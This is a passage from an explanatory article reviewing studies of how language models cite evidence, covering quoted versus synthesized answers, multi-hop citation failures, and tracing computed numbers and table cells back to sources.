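A system that gave *several quotes and no conclusion* would leave at least 3% of QASPER's answerable questions unanswered, because they have nothing to quote. It might leave as many as 42% unanswered, which is the share whose answers annotators did not copy from the text. The range is wide because we can't tell from the annotations how much readers are willing to work out for themselves.

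With *several quotes plus a conclusion*, the only clear loss is the 3% of cases where the answer depends on something the paper never mentions. Even then, a system could cite what the paper does cover and state that it found no mention. Any other losses depend on whether the model finds all the evidence and draws the right conclusion from it, which we can't predict by counting questions.

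## A human-rated comparison of quoted and synthesized answers

Theodora Worledge, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University tested how much readers mind working out a conclusion for themselves, which counting the passages that hold the evidence cannot measure. For the main experiment in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (November 2024), they had seven systems answer 480 questions, some mostly in quotations and some in free prose. People rated the answers, and a timer recorded how long they took to check the citations.

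### How the experiment worked

Like a search engine, the simplest system returned a list of snippets, each about 1,000 characters of a web page. For the quoted answers, GPT-4 quoted word for word from such snippets. Worledge and colleagues generated each of these answers ten times and kept the version with the fewest unquoted words, so quotations made up 82% of the text.

GPT-4 then rewrote every quoted answer in three ways, without seeing the snippets again. It only reworded the text for the paraphrased version, made it more concise for the entailed version, which left it free to draw conclusions, and added information for the abstractive version. The best feature of the design is that all three rewrites start from the same quotations, so differences in their ratings mostly reflect the form of the answer rather than which snippets the search happened to find.

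The other two systems didn't share those quotations. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory, and Google's Vertex software then looked for web passages to cite. The other was the public Gemini app of August and September 2024, with citations from its "Double-check response" feature.

The questions came from four sets. One contained real Google searches, and another put "Explain to a third-grader" in front of such searches. The third was 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the fourth contained consumers' medical questions, answered in articles on the health site WebMD. The systems had to find their own pages for the Google searches. 2WikiMultiHopQA and the medical set came with passages known to contain the answer, which made the task easier by removing the search step.

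Thirty-one people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the answers after taking a qualifying test and receiving individual feedback. Fourteen of them returned about a month later to check the citations of GPT-4 with Vertex and of Gemini. No rater checked citations for the same question in two forms, so nobody got faster by remembering the sources.

The raters scored each answer from 1 to 3 for fluency and for *perceived utility*. An answer earned the top mark for utility if it was concise and seemed satisfying. Under this definition, a long answer loses points, and a rater who doesn't know the subject can give a false answer full marks. Raters then judged citation coverage and citation precision sentence by sentence, and could read the whole snippet around each quotation.

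*Time to verify* is how long a rater takes to decide whether a sentence's citations together support all of it. Because some people read faster than others, Worledge and colleagues divided each time by the same rater's average for quoted sentences. A value of 2 means the sentence took twice as long to check as that rater's average quoted sentence.

### What the headline figures compare

Perceived utility was over 200% higher for answers that GPT-4 wrote from memory than for search snippets, but citation coverage was over 50% lower. Raters took up to three times as long to check sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex as to check quoted ones.

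An average on a scale from 1 to 3 can't rise by more than 200%, so Worledge and colleagues probably shifted the scale to start at zero before calculating the first of these figures. It doesn't mean that readers found the answers three times as useful. For a designer deciding whether a system may state conclusions, the relevant comparison is between quoted and entailed answers, not between raw snippets and a model's memory. The differences between quoted and entailed answers are much smaller.

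The table's coverage figures are based on Worledge and colleagues' counts of unsupported sentences. The coverage they report, which excludes sentences that need no citation, is 43.4% for GPT-4 with Vertex and 15.0% for Gemini.

| System | Average words | Sentences fully supported | Citations per cited sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snippets | 236 | not given | not given |
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 1.19 |
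| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% | 1.75 |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 43% | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 48 | 17% | 1.00 |

Entailed answers have about five percentage points less coverage than quoted ones, but they are 42% shorter and raters find them clearly more useful. Drawing conclusions accounts for very little of the total fall in coverage. Most of it happens further down the table, where the model adds facts of its own or a program looks for citations afterwards.

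Gaps in support are harder to spot in entailed answers, though. Of the quoted sentences that lacked full support, 68% had no citation at all, which a reader can see at a glance. Only 20% of the entailed sentences that lacked full support had no citation. Another 67% had a relevant citation that supported only part of the sentence, which a reader won't notice without checking every claim.

Paraphrasing alone added over 40% to checking time, even though a paraphrase is supposed to mean exactly what the quotation means, because the reader has to compare two wordings. The instructions told raters to trust that every quotation was exact, so they had nothing to compare when checking one. That is reasonable if software guarantees the match, but quoting would save less time in a system where the model types out its own quotations.

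The time per sentence also makes quoted answers seem quicker to check than they are, because they have more sentences. Worledge and colleagues also timed the checking of whole answers in which every sentence had a citation. Entailed answers took about as long as quoted ones or longer, depending on the set of questions. These results are noisy, but they suggest that someone who checks every sentence saves far less time with quotations than the factor of three implies, though someone who checks only one important sentence saves more.

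### The answer that never says "no"

The earlier example of the two film directors, one Argentine and one British, comes from this experiment. The quoted answer consists of four quotations that provide every premise, naming both directors and giving their nationalities, but neither it nor the paraphrase contains the answer "no". The entailed version begins with "No" but lacks a citation for the first director's nationality.

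Worledge and colleagues call this failure "premises without conclusions". To see how common it was, they sorted the quoted answers that scored below the top mark for utility by what was wrong with them. Of 153 sampled answers to multi-hop questions, 40 scored below the top mark, and 21 of those 40 (52.5%) gave premises without the conclusion, which is about 14% of the sample. That share was much lower in the other sets.

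| Question set | Quoted answers sampled | Below the top mark | Premises without conclusion | Share of sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google searches | 131 | 40 | 4 | 3% |
| "Explain to a third-grader" | 141 | 39 | 3 | 2% |
| Multi-hop | 153 | 40 | 21 | 14% |
| Medical | 129 | 25 | 2 | 2% |

I read the 14% as the share of answers where the missing conclusion bothered a rater, or at least accompanied a lower mark. The conclusion was probably missing more often than that. Almost three quarters of the quoted multi-hop answers got the top mark, although the format discourages conclusions. Some of those questions ask for a name, which a quotation can contain. In other cases, the rater may have worked out the answer and not minded having to do so.

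The 14% also can't be attributed entirely to missing conclusions, because 25 of the same 40 answers were too long. At least six must have had both faults, and a rater may have marked those down for length alone.

Length was the more common complaint, affecting 80% of the low-rated medical answers. The quoted answer to a question about how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar strings together nine quotations, including one about the needle and one about the test strip. Quoted answers for third-graders failed mostly on style. Few web pages explain the Episcopal Church without words like "synodical", so a quote-only system can be accurate and still be useless to an eight-year-old.

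When a quoted answer fell below the top mark for utility, its entailed version got the top mark in 89.6% of cases and its paraphrase in 65.4%. Part of that improvement is probably due to chance, because if an answer gets a low mark partly by bad luck, almost any second version will tend to do better. This effect applies to both versions, so the 24-point difference between them is a better guide to what condensing and concluding add.

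None of this shows that the conclusions were right. One entailed answer reads "Yes, Vavan and Kukuyevka are not located in the same country", which contradicts itself. Gemini gave birth years of 1956 and 1937 for two directors, then said the one born in 1956 was born earlier. Worledge and colleagues don't report how often such errors occurred, a serious gap for anyone deciding whether models should be allowed to infer. A system that only quotes would avoid both mistakes, but it can still mislead. One quoted answer about the right to property in India presented an option from a multiple-choice question as fact.

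The systems also differed in how often they declined to answer. On 300 sampled questions where they had to find their own pages, the systems that began with quotations declined 44 times. In 32 of those cases the search had found nothing useful, and in the other 12 GPT-4 declined although the answer was in the passages. GPT-4 answering from memory declined only 4 times. When the dataset supplied the passages, the quotation-based systems answered all 300 questions, while GPT-4 with Vertex declined 28 and Gemini 42. Requiring a source before writing therefore left more questions unanswered when the systems had to search for one. We can't use these counts to compare quoting with inferring, because the entailed answers were rewrites of the quoted ones and so were missing whenever the quoted ones were.

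### Choosing quotations before writing

Citation precision was between 95% and 100% for quoted answers and all three kinds of rewrite, but significantly lower for GPT-4 with Vertex and for Gemini. Worledge and colleagues reviewed samples of the citations that raters had rejected and excluded those rejected by mistake, including 13 of the 16 from quoted answers. The remaining errors affected 0.2% of citations in quoted answers and 2% in entailed ones, compared with 18% for GPT-4 with Vertex and 11% for Gemini.

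The order of the steps explains this. GPT-4 writes an entailed answer from a few quotations it has already picked as relevant. It still has to match citations to sentences after writing them, but it chooses only among those quotations, and each sentence almost certainly came from one of them. A program that looks for sources only after writing has to search the web for text that supports a finished sentence, and such text may not exist.

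It also tends to find passages that share keywords with the sentence but don't support it. These made up between two thirds and three quarters of the errors by Vertex and Gemini. For example, Vertex cited a page on how the International Organization for Standardization punctuates its documents as support for a statement about the purpose of plain English.

Finding sources is even harder when a claim needs several of them together. Vertex scores each source separately, and Gemini attached at most one citation to a sentence, so both can miss sources that support a claim only in combination. Worledge and colleagues suggest splitting the sentence into smaller claims that can each be supported by one source, but they note that multi-hop answers may leave out the crucial smaller claim. For example, a sentence about someone's maternal grandfather may not identify the mother.

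The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of when a system cites, because the two kinds of system also differ in what information the model had when it wrote and which software added the citations. Other evidence is mixed. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) introduced a method that selects spans before writing. In summaries of several documents, its citations were on average 45 times shorter than those of a standard baseline, and people checked them in roughly half the time.

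Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found that citing after writing produced more of the known correct citations than citing while writing. They mostly used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On the FEVER claims, their most advanced method for citing afterwards produced 74% of the known correct citations, against 27% for citing while writing. But citing while writing was more accurate, scoring 94% against 75% on a combined measure of precision and completeness.

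This is consistent with the 2024 result, because a model can add citations as it writes without having chosen its evidence first. It suggests that when a model cites matters less than whether it writes from a small set of relevant quotations. Yeginbergen and colleagues found a weakness in citing afterwards that resembles the keyword errors. Their system ranked candidate spans by similarity to the claim, but the most similar span did not always support the claim best.

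### Whether the trade-off persists

GPT-4 and the 2024 version of Gemini are now old models. Later studies test only parts of the comparison, and their results suggest partial improvement. The stronger models of 2026 can copy short quotations almost without error, but the quotations often don't support all of the model's answer.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes. The models answered from clinical guidelines and had to support each claim with a verbatim quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%, and GPT-5.4 reached 75.6%. In most failures, the quotation lacked a detail that was in the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin in pregnancy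 "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation confirmed only the aspirin and the dose, not when to start.

These percentages aren't comparable with the 85% coverage of entailed answers in 2024, because the automatic judge saw only the quotation, whereas the earlier raters could also read the text around it. The judge agreed closely with two human annotators, who were both authors of the study. When another model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%, so most of the problem was in choosing what to quote. Telling the models that quotations must support every point of a sentence helped most of them but didn't eliminate the problem.

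A possible reason is that short quotations are often poor evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, divided documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and asked four open models to cite the chunks. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. The best chunk size was usually four to eight sentences. It beat single-sentence chunks by a median of 40% on a score that combines precision and coverage, while the correctness of the answers hardly changed. In one case the model cited the sentence that named a person but not the nearby sentence that stated the relationship in question. Some of the gain may arise only because a longer chunk is more likely to contain something relevant. Even if longer passages are better evidence, they give the reader more to read.

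Forcing quotations to be exact can still make answers less fluent. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, let a model switch between writing freely and a mode that only copies continuous text from the source. Earlier methods that mix quotation with free text got fewer than 40% of their quotations exactly right in technical fields. The new method made quotations nearly perfect and gave more exactly correct answers, but it scored somewhat lower on automatic measures of fluency.

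*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to judge AI answers about three science articles. 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. A correct judgment took 45.8 seconds on average with the full article, 33.0 seconds with three retrieved paragraphs, and 25.4 seconds with an explanation written by a language model. But people who read the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers when only 70% were right, and they caught fewer errors than the other groups. People with the retrieved paragraphs accepted 64.7%, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people with the full article.

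Time to verify can therefore mislead as a measure, because a reader can be fast by not checking. *HoT* (2025) found a similar problem when it tested highlighting the facts that an answer relies on. Highlights cut checking time by nearly 25%, to about 47 seconds, but users correctly judged only 55% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 84% of its right ones.

Answers that combined information were also harder to judge in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. For lists and summaries, people given the full article were more accurate than people given the explanation, while for simple facts the form of support made no significant difference. This exploratory result needs confirmation, but it fits the longer checking times that Worledge and colleagues measured for entailed sentences.

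Better presentation can save some of that time. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared giving readers a selected set of evidence sentences with showing them one sentence at a time, starting with the most useful. With the ranked sentences, readers judged 94% of claims correctly instead of 74%, and they read an average of 2.48 sentences per claim instead of 3.85. Verifying a claim required only 1.88 sentences on average.

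## Controlled tests: chains of facts across documents

To answer the question about the library director's training, a model needs both the annual report, which names her, and her staff profile, which describes her training. Suppose it answers "civil engineering" and cites only the profile, which does not mention her post. The answer is right and its words appear in the cited passage, so it looks well supported, but the passage only shows that somebody trained as an engineer. A reader who doesn't know who runs the library would have to search the other documents for her name. An answer drawn from the wrong person's profile, with a citation to it, would look just as convincing.

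To measure how often models leave out a link like this, researchers build tests in which they know beforehand which documents each answer needs.

### Right answers with missing evidence

Buchmann and Gurevych use the term *citation failure* for a correct answer whose citations are incomplete or wrong. In a *response failure*, the answer is wrong, so no citation could support it. Their example is a question about when a coup occurred in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. Answering "1960" is a response failure, while answering "28 March 2004" without citing the document about the capital is a citation failure.

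Earlier tests mixed the two, and many relied on a language model to judge whether the citations were sufficient. The accuracy of such judges can drop to about 50% in complex cases. CiteControl, which Buchmann and Gurevych released in 2025 and revised in 2026, avoids both problems. Each question comes with about 20 documents, and an answer key lists the ones needed to answer it. The model gives a short answer followed by document numbers. A program discards the wrong answers and, for the rest, calculates *recall*, the share of the necessary documents that the model cited. If a question needs *n* documents, only the first *n* + 1 citations count, so citing every document doesn't help.

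The questions come from four datasets. In RepliQA, the answer appears word for word in one paragraph. BoolQ-M contains yes-or-no questions about one paragraph, with invented names so that models can't rely on memory. MuSiQue contains the chains of two to four facts described earlier. NeoQA uses invented news articles, and its questions either form a two-step chain or ask how much time passed between two events.

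Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models. The table shows recall for six of them. The last column, calculated from the paper's error counts, is the share of correct MuSiQue answers that lacked at least one necessary document.

| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA | Correct MuSiQue answers with evidence missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 | 30% |
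| GPT-5-Mini | 99.6 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 91.0 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 100% |

Every model with more than about three billion parameters scored above 95 when one document was enough, but all of them did worse when the answer needed several documents.

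At a recall of 87.0, more than one answer in eight is incomplete, because an answer that cites only one of its two necessary documents still gets half credit. GPT-5.2 left out evidence in 504 of its roughly 1,660 correct MuSiQue answers. It gave a correct and fully cited answer to about 48% of all MuSiQue questions and 84% of all NeoQA questions. The MuSiQue percentage is probably somewhat too low, because the scoring program requires a close match in wording and may reject some correct answers.

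Most of these failures are omissions. In its incomplete MuSiQue answers, GPT-5.2 gave one citation too few on average, and 89% of the citations it did give were right.

The table may understate the differences between models. Each model's recall covers only the questions it answered correctly, and for a weak model those are mostly the easy ones.

### Why the start of the chain goes uncited

Recall was highest for the document that contains the answer and dropped for documents earlier in the chain. Buchmann and Gurevych attribute this to wording. In MuSiQue, the last document contains 97% of the answer's words on average, while the earlier documents contain between 7% and 12%, about the same as the decoys. A method that looks for text resembling the answer will therefore find the last document easily but can't tell the earlier ones from the decoys. In the library example, searching for "civil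 engineering" would find the profile but not the annual report.

Missing words can't be the whole explanation, though. A paragraph that answers a yes-or-no question rarely contains the word "yes", yet most models cited the right paragraph in BoolQ-M almost every time. Models seem to have trouble when one necessary document contains the answer and another doesn't.

The time-span questions in NeoQA support this. One asks how long passed between a property company's release of preliminary findings and a technical firm's discovery of a fault in surveillance cameras. A model has to calculate the answer, 28 days, from a date in each article. Most models cited their evidence more completely on these questions than on two-step chains, even though they also require arithmetic. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that when the answer is visible in one document, models tend to cite that document, whereas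 a calculated answer doesn't appear in any one of them. The wording of the questions is unlikely to explain the difference, since both kinds share about two thirds of their words with the articles needed to answer them.

If the same holds for the library documents, a model should be more likely to cite both annual reports for the rise in visits than to cite both sources for the director's training.

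CiteControl's instructions may have made the omissions worse. They limited MuSiQue answers to a single phrase with no explanation, so a model could not write "The director is...", the sentence where a citation of the annual report would naturally go. The instructions did ask for all the paragraphs needed to verify the answer and included three worked examples. But the scores come from very terse answers, and models may do better when they write out each step.

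### Whether the model had the missing link

The obvious interpretation is that models use facts that they don't cite. A model that gives the right date for the coup has presumably identified Kinshasa as the capital and only failed to cite its source for that.

The models' internal workings provide some evidence for this. While generating text, a language model calculates *attention* weights, which control how strongly each earlier piece of text influences the next one. Buchmann and Gurevych used these weights to rank the documents. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best attention-based method raised recall on MuSiQue from 54.3 to 72.7. Combining attention, the model's own citations and two search programs raised it to 80.9. For Qwen3-32B, attention alone gave lower recall than the model's own citations (70.5 against 76.1), but combining the two raised it to 83.7.

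Part of this gain comes from citing more documents. The ranking always cites the maximum allowed, which is one more than necessary, whereas the models usually stop too early. A real system also wouldn't have an answer key showing how many documents it needs.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model followed the chain. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) tested models on questions that required combining two documents in different languages. In up to 33% of cases, models answered the whole question correctly but failed to work out the linking fact when asked for it separately. In up to 18% of cases, they answered both parts correctly but got the final answer wrong.

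Some of the correct answers in CiteControl probably came from memory or guesswork too. GPT-5.2 scored 75.8 out of 100 on MuSiQue for word overlap with the correct answers when it had the documents, and 36.0 without them. On NeoQA, which offers six possible answers, it chose correctly 46.7% of the time without seeing the articles. Random guessing would give 17%, and the events are fictional, so the answer options must reveal a lot about which one is correct. But memory doesn't seem to cause the missing citations, because on MuSiQue, models cited their evidence more completely for questions they could also answer without documents.

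So citation failure probably includes both models that found the link but left it out and models that guessed. The reader has the same problem either way. Buchmann and Gurevych treat a citation as a way to check an answer, rather than a record of how the model reached it, so a citation added after a lucky guess can still serve that purpose.

### Newer tests with stricter scoring

Some later models can cite both facts almost every time. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, numbered the lines of long texts and asked models to cite every line on which an answer depended. In their simplest test, one line states that a company launched a product called FitBand, another states that the company is based in Mumbai, and the rest contain unrelated facts. In texts of 10,000 characters, all the leading models they tested gave the right answer and cited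 both lines at least 98% of the time.

A harder version hides the facts in book text up to a million characters long. One line states that a character is vegan, another states that brandade is made with salted cod, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. Gemini 3 Flash cited the line about the character in 99.5% of cases and the line about the dish in 99.8%. GPT-5 scored 95.1% and 98.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.6% and 21.4%.

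Sonnet may have skipped the line about the dish because it had already learned in training that brandade contains fish. That would make the ingredient an unstated premise of its answer, and a gap for any reader who doesn't know French cooking. The older o3-mini cited the dish more often than the character (88.4% against 54.9%), so models don't always drop the earlier link.

Results were much worse on real news. Banerjee and colleagues used 50 questions that each needed two to four facts from different articles, and mixed those articles with 20 others.

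| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer with all evidence cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 8% |

The scoring was harsh because a model had to cite the exact sentences in the answer key, although news articles often repeat a fact, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that real questions may have several valid sets of evidence. CiteControl only required the right paragraph or article. The 28% also represents only 14 of 50 answers, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Even so, the gap between the columns is too large to be due to chance, and repeated facts are unlikely to explain all of it.

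Asking for citations did not make the answers noticeably worse. When the prompt asked for citations as well as an answer, the share of correct answers rose from 82% to 86% for GPT-5 and from 68% to 82% for Sonnet 4.5, and fell from 80% to 78% for Gemini 3 Flash. Only Sonnet's change is large enough to be notable in a sample of this size.

Xiang, Han and Ding (2026) found a similar problem in *BRIDGE*, which tests questions about long scientific papers whose answers may depend on text, tables and figures together. Models often failed to combine and cite evidence properly, which a test that scored only final answers would have missed.

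### Following the path with LogicScore

When a model writes out its reasoning, every sentence can have a good citation even though a step is missing. *LOGICSCORE* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. In one answer, a model wrote that Steve Stevens played the guitar part, that he released the album *Atomic Playboys*, and that Warner Bros. Records is a subsidiary of Warner Music Group. It concluded that the owner is Warner Music Group. Nothing in the answer connects Stevens or his album to Warner Bros. Records.

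LogicScore looks for such holes by working backward:

1. A language model splits the written answer into single statements.
2. The program picks a statement that contains the correct final answer and notes the other name in it, in this case Warner Bros. Records.
3. It looks for another statement with that name, notes the next name, and continues until it reaches a name from the question or runs out of statements.

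The answer scores 1 for *completeness* if the search reaches the question, and 0 otherwise. Yan and colleagues then calculate *conciseness* by dividing the number of statements on the path by the number in the answer. If there is no path, conciseness is 0.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 35.11% on conciseness, although its citations had a precision of 92.85%. Both scores are possible because precision measures only how relevant each citation is to its own sentence. It doesn't penalize missing sentences or well-cited sentences that contribute nothing to the conclusion.

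An answer can be well reasoned and still get a low conciseness score. Suppose an answer names the library's director, describes her training, and adds two accurate, well-cited sentences about her career. Two of its four statements are on the path, so it scores 50%. The extra sentences give the reader more to check but don't weaken the argument. If the model deleted the sentence that identifies the director, the score would fall to zero.

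Completeness is the more useful number for deciding whether a conclusion has its support. The 35.11% appears in the paper's abstract and introduction but matches none of the scores in its main results, which are as follows for Gemini 3 Pro:

| Dataset | Completeness | Conciseness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 78.65% | 39.69% |
| MuSiQue | 59.21% | 38.98% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 85.78% | 53.93% |

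The conciseness scores for HotpotQA and MuSiQue are almost the same, but for different reasons. On HotpotQA, Gemini lost about 39 points for extra statements and about 21 for missing paths. On MuSiQue, it lost about 20 points for extra statements and about 41 for missing paths. Gemini's completeness on MuSiQue also fell as the chains got longer, from 64.71% for two-step questions to 48.46% for four-step ones.

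Wrong answers cause some of those missing paths. The search starts from the correct answer, so it usually has no starting point if the model gave a different one. LogicScore therefore mixes response failures with gaps in reasoning, whereas CiteControl separates the two.

The result also depends on how a language model parses the text. Asked where the astronaut Ulrich Walter's employer has its headquarters, GPT-4o wrote that he trained at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and that DLR has a control center in Cologne. Cologne is correct, and every citation was good. Yan and colleagues classify the chain as broken, which seems right, because Walter could train at DLR without being employed there, and a control center need not be a headquarters. A program has to interpret the statements to detect this, because a search that only matched names could still connect Cologne to DLR and DLR to Walter.

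The parsing seems to work fairly well. In a check of 100 answers, human annotators judged about 97% of the conversions into statements correct, and their completeness judgments agreed closely with LogicScore's. It is unclear which model judged completeness. The paper names GPT-4o-mini in one passage but in another describes each model assessing its own answers, which could favor some models over others.

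### Questions without a known set of evidence

CiteControl and LogicScore both give the model the documents it needs. A real system usually has to find them, and a search that works well for one fact may not work for a chain. Banerjee and colleagues searched 609 news articles for the passages most similar to each question. The top ten passages contained at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%.

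*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports similar trouble on MuSiQue, where only 49.1% of 6,404 reasoning steps could be answered from the passages the system retrieved. Better search would fix only about half of the failures, because in the others the system had retrieved the right passage but still lacked the fact it needed. High recall in CiteControl therefore does not guarantee complete citations in a product that does its own searching.

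Open questions are even harder to score because they have no fixed list of necessary documents. If the question is "Are the county's libraries growing?", one good answer might cite the visits to each branch and another might cite budgets or opening hours, so there is no agreed total for calculating recall.

Buchmann and Gurevych had to stop measuring recall when they moved on to questions about research papers and summaries of government reports, because the available annotations did not list all the valid evidence. Instead, they used automatic checkers to judge whether two cited passages supported each statement. By this measure, Qwen3-32B's own citations supported 63.5% of its answers about papers and 48.3% of its summary sentences. The checkers are just over 75% accurate on such material, so either figure could be off by a lot.

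## Controlled tests: numbers computed from documents

A model that cites both annual reports for the rise in library visits has cited all the evidence it needs, but the reader also has to know what the model did with the two figures:

(54,000 − 48,000) / 48,000 = 0.125, or 12.5%

Few people would object to this step, and even Wikipedia, which forbids its editors to add their own conclusions, allows routine calculations. But if the model divides by the wrong year's figure, it gets 6,000 / 54,000, or 11.1%. This answer has the same two citations as the right one, both quotations are exact, and the division is correct, so the list of sources doesn't reveal the mistake.

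### What makes 12.5% checkable

A reader can catch the mistake if the citation sets out the whole calculation:

| Part | Library example |
| --- | --- |
| First input | "54,000 visits", from the annual report for 2025 |
| Its role | Visits to this library in the whole of 2025 |
| Second input | "48,000 visits", from the annual report for 2024 |
| Its role | Visits to the same library in the whole of 2024, the base for the comparison |
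| Formula | (first − second) / second |
| Rounding | None, since the result is exactly 12.5% |

The *role* of an input is what the number measures, for whom, over what period and in what unit. If the library had started including website visits in its count in 2025, the comparison would be wrong even though both figures were accurate.

Rounding in the sources also limits how precise a computed figure can be. If the library rounds its totals to the nearest thousand, the true value could be anywhere from 47,500 to 48,500 for the earlier total and from 53,500 to 54,500 for the later one. The rise could then be as low as 10.3% or as high as 14.7%, so the sources don't support the ".5" in 12.5%.

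In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) gave three AI agents 540 questions about documents that companies and investment managers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and checked each number's value and role separately. The value check tests whether a number's digits match the cited source or, for a computed number, whether the agent's own inputs produce it. The role check, which they call "binding", tests whether the number belongs to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the answer gives it. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 reported $542 as "$0.54 million" because it took a column in dollars to be in thousands. This answer passes the value check, which ignores scale, but fails the role check.

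| Model | Passed value check | Passed role check | Right value, wrong role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

The last column includes mistakes like using the wrong denominator, where the agent does correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs or with the wrong operation. These account for 39 of Claude's 90 errors in that column, 37 of GPT-6 Astra's 71 and 103 of DeepSeek's 233. The rates depend on an automatic scorer, and a financial analyst's review suggests that about 20% of its failures and 5% of its passes on the role check are wrong. The agents also had to use a fixed search procedure that often missed relevant passages. Still, the leading models of late 2026 rarely miscopy a number, and most of their remaining errors concern what the number means.

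### Counts and totals

A percentage change has two inputs, so a reader can easily see whether one is missing. A total has one input for each item, and the citation must show that every item was counted exactly once. A reader can't tell from the sum alone whether it covers visits to four of the county's branches or all five. A total can also be too high if, say, the main library's figure already includes a small branch in the same building. Every cited figure may be accurate in both cases. The reader therefore needs a list of what belongs in the total as well as a figure for each item, though these don't show whether the source itself is complete.

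There is no short citation for a total, because even a minimal set of evidence has to include every item that isn't zero.

The hardest questions in NumTrace ask for the combined holding of an investment manager and its affiliates. When asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was the holding of one member of the group. The group held 2,854,645. On such questions, 41.9% to 48.5% of the agents' numbers passed the role check, compared with 87.8% to 100% for questions about one manager's position on the same form. In half of the errors where the value was right but the role was wrong, the agent had given one manager's own holding as the group total.

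The filing rules cause part of the difficulty. Some amendments replace the earlier rows and others add to them, so an agent that doesn't know which kind it has can count shares twice or leave them out. The percentages are uncertain because the questions cover only nine groups. They are probably too high, because the analyst rejected 11 of 14 group answers that the scorer had passed.

Counting things mentioned in running text is harder still, because there are no rows to add up and the same item may appear under several names. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, wrote 362 counting questions about 45 research papers, such as how many datasets researchers use for multi-hop questions, and then mixed in unrelated papers. Their search method, designed to find every relevant passage, found 21% of those passages with GPT-4o-mini and 49% with Gemini 3 Flash.

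These are older models, but one result shows that a nearly correct count is poor evidence that a system found the items it claims to have counted, which is a problem for any test that scores only the final count. With GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary search found less than 1% of the relevant passages, yet its counts were off by only 2.3 on average, compared with 3.2 for the more thorough method. More than half of the correct answers were five or lower, so a guess would often come close.

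### Finding the right table cells

Many of the numbers people want to compare are in tables, where a citation can point to a single cell. But a computed answer may contain none of the values it depends on. For example, if a table gives an event's start and end times, the duration computed from them, "50 seconds", appears in neither cell.

In *TRACEBACK*, Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2026) built a system that starts from a finished answer and looks for the smallest set of table cells that supports it, including cells the answer does not mention. Language models first select the relevant columns and rows. They then split the question into smaller ones, such as "What is the start time of the event?", find the cells that answer each, and link those cells to phrases in the answer.

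One of their examples asks which renewable energy source is the most efficient among those that cost at most $50 per megawatt-hour and score at least 3 for scalability. The answer is wind power, at 30–45% efficiency. Citing only the efficiency cell would leave out the cost and scalability cells that show wind power qualifies. Strictly, a reader also needs the cells that rule out the other sources, since hydropower and geothermal energy are more efficient but cost too much. A claim that something ranks highest therefore has the same completeness problem as a total.

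Anvekar and colleagues tested a GPT-4o version of the system on about 1,500 answers for which people had marked the necessary cells. Including unnecessary cells lowers precision, and omitting necessary ones lowers recall. The last two columns of the table give the best score any competing method reached on each measure.

| Tables | TraceBack precision | TraceBack recall | Best other precision | Best other recall |
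| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia (ToTTo) | 74.2 | 67.1 | 42.7 | 53.8 |
| Wikipedia (FetaQA) | 89.8 | 78.8 | 56.5 | 46.2 |
| Airline annual reports (AITQA) | 52.4 | 95.2 | 32.0 | 97.1 |

Splitting the question into smaller ones seems to be the step that finds the unmentioned cells. Without it, recall on FetaQA fell from 78.8 to 68.3 and precision from 89.8 to 65.4. Narrowing down the table first helped on the Wikipedia tables, but on the airline reports precision was much higher without it (86.3) and recall was only two points lower.

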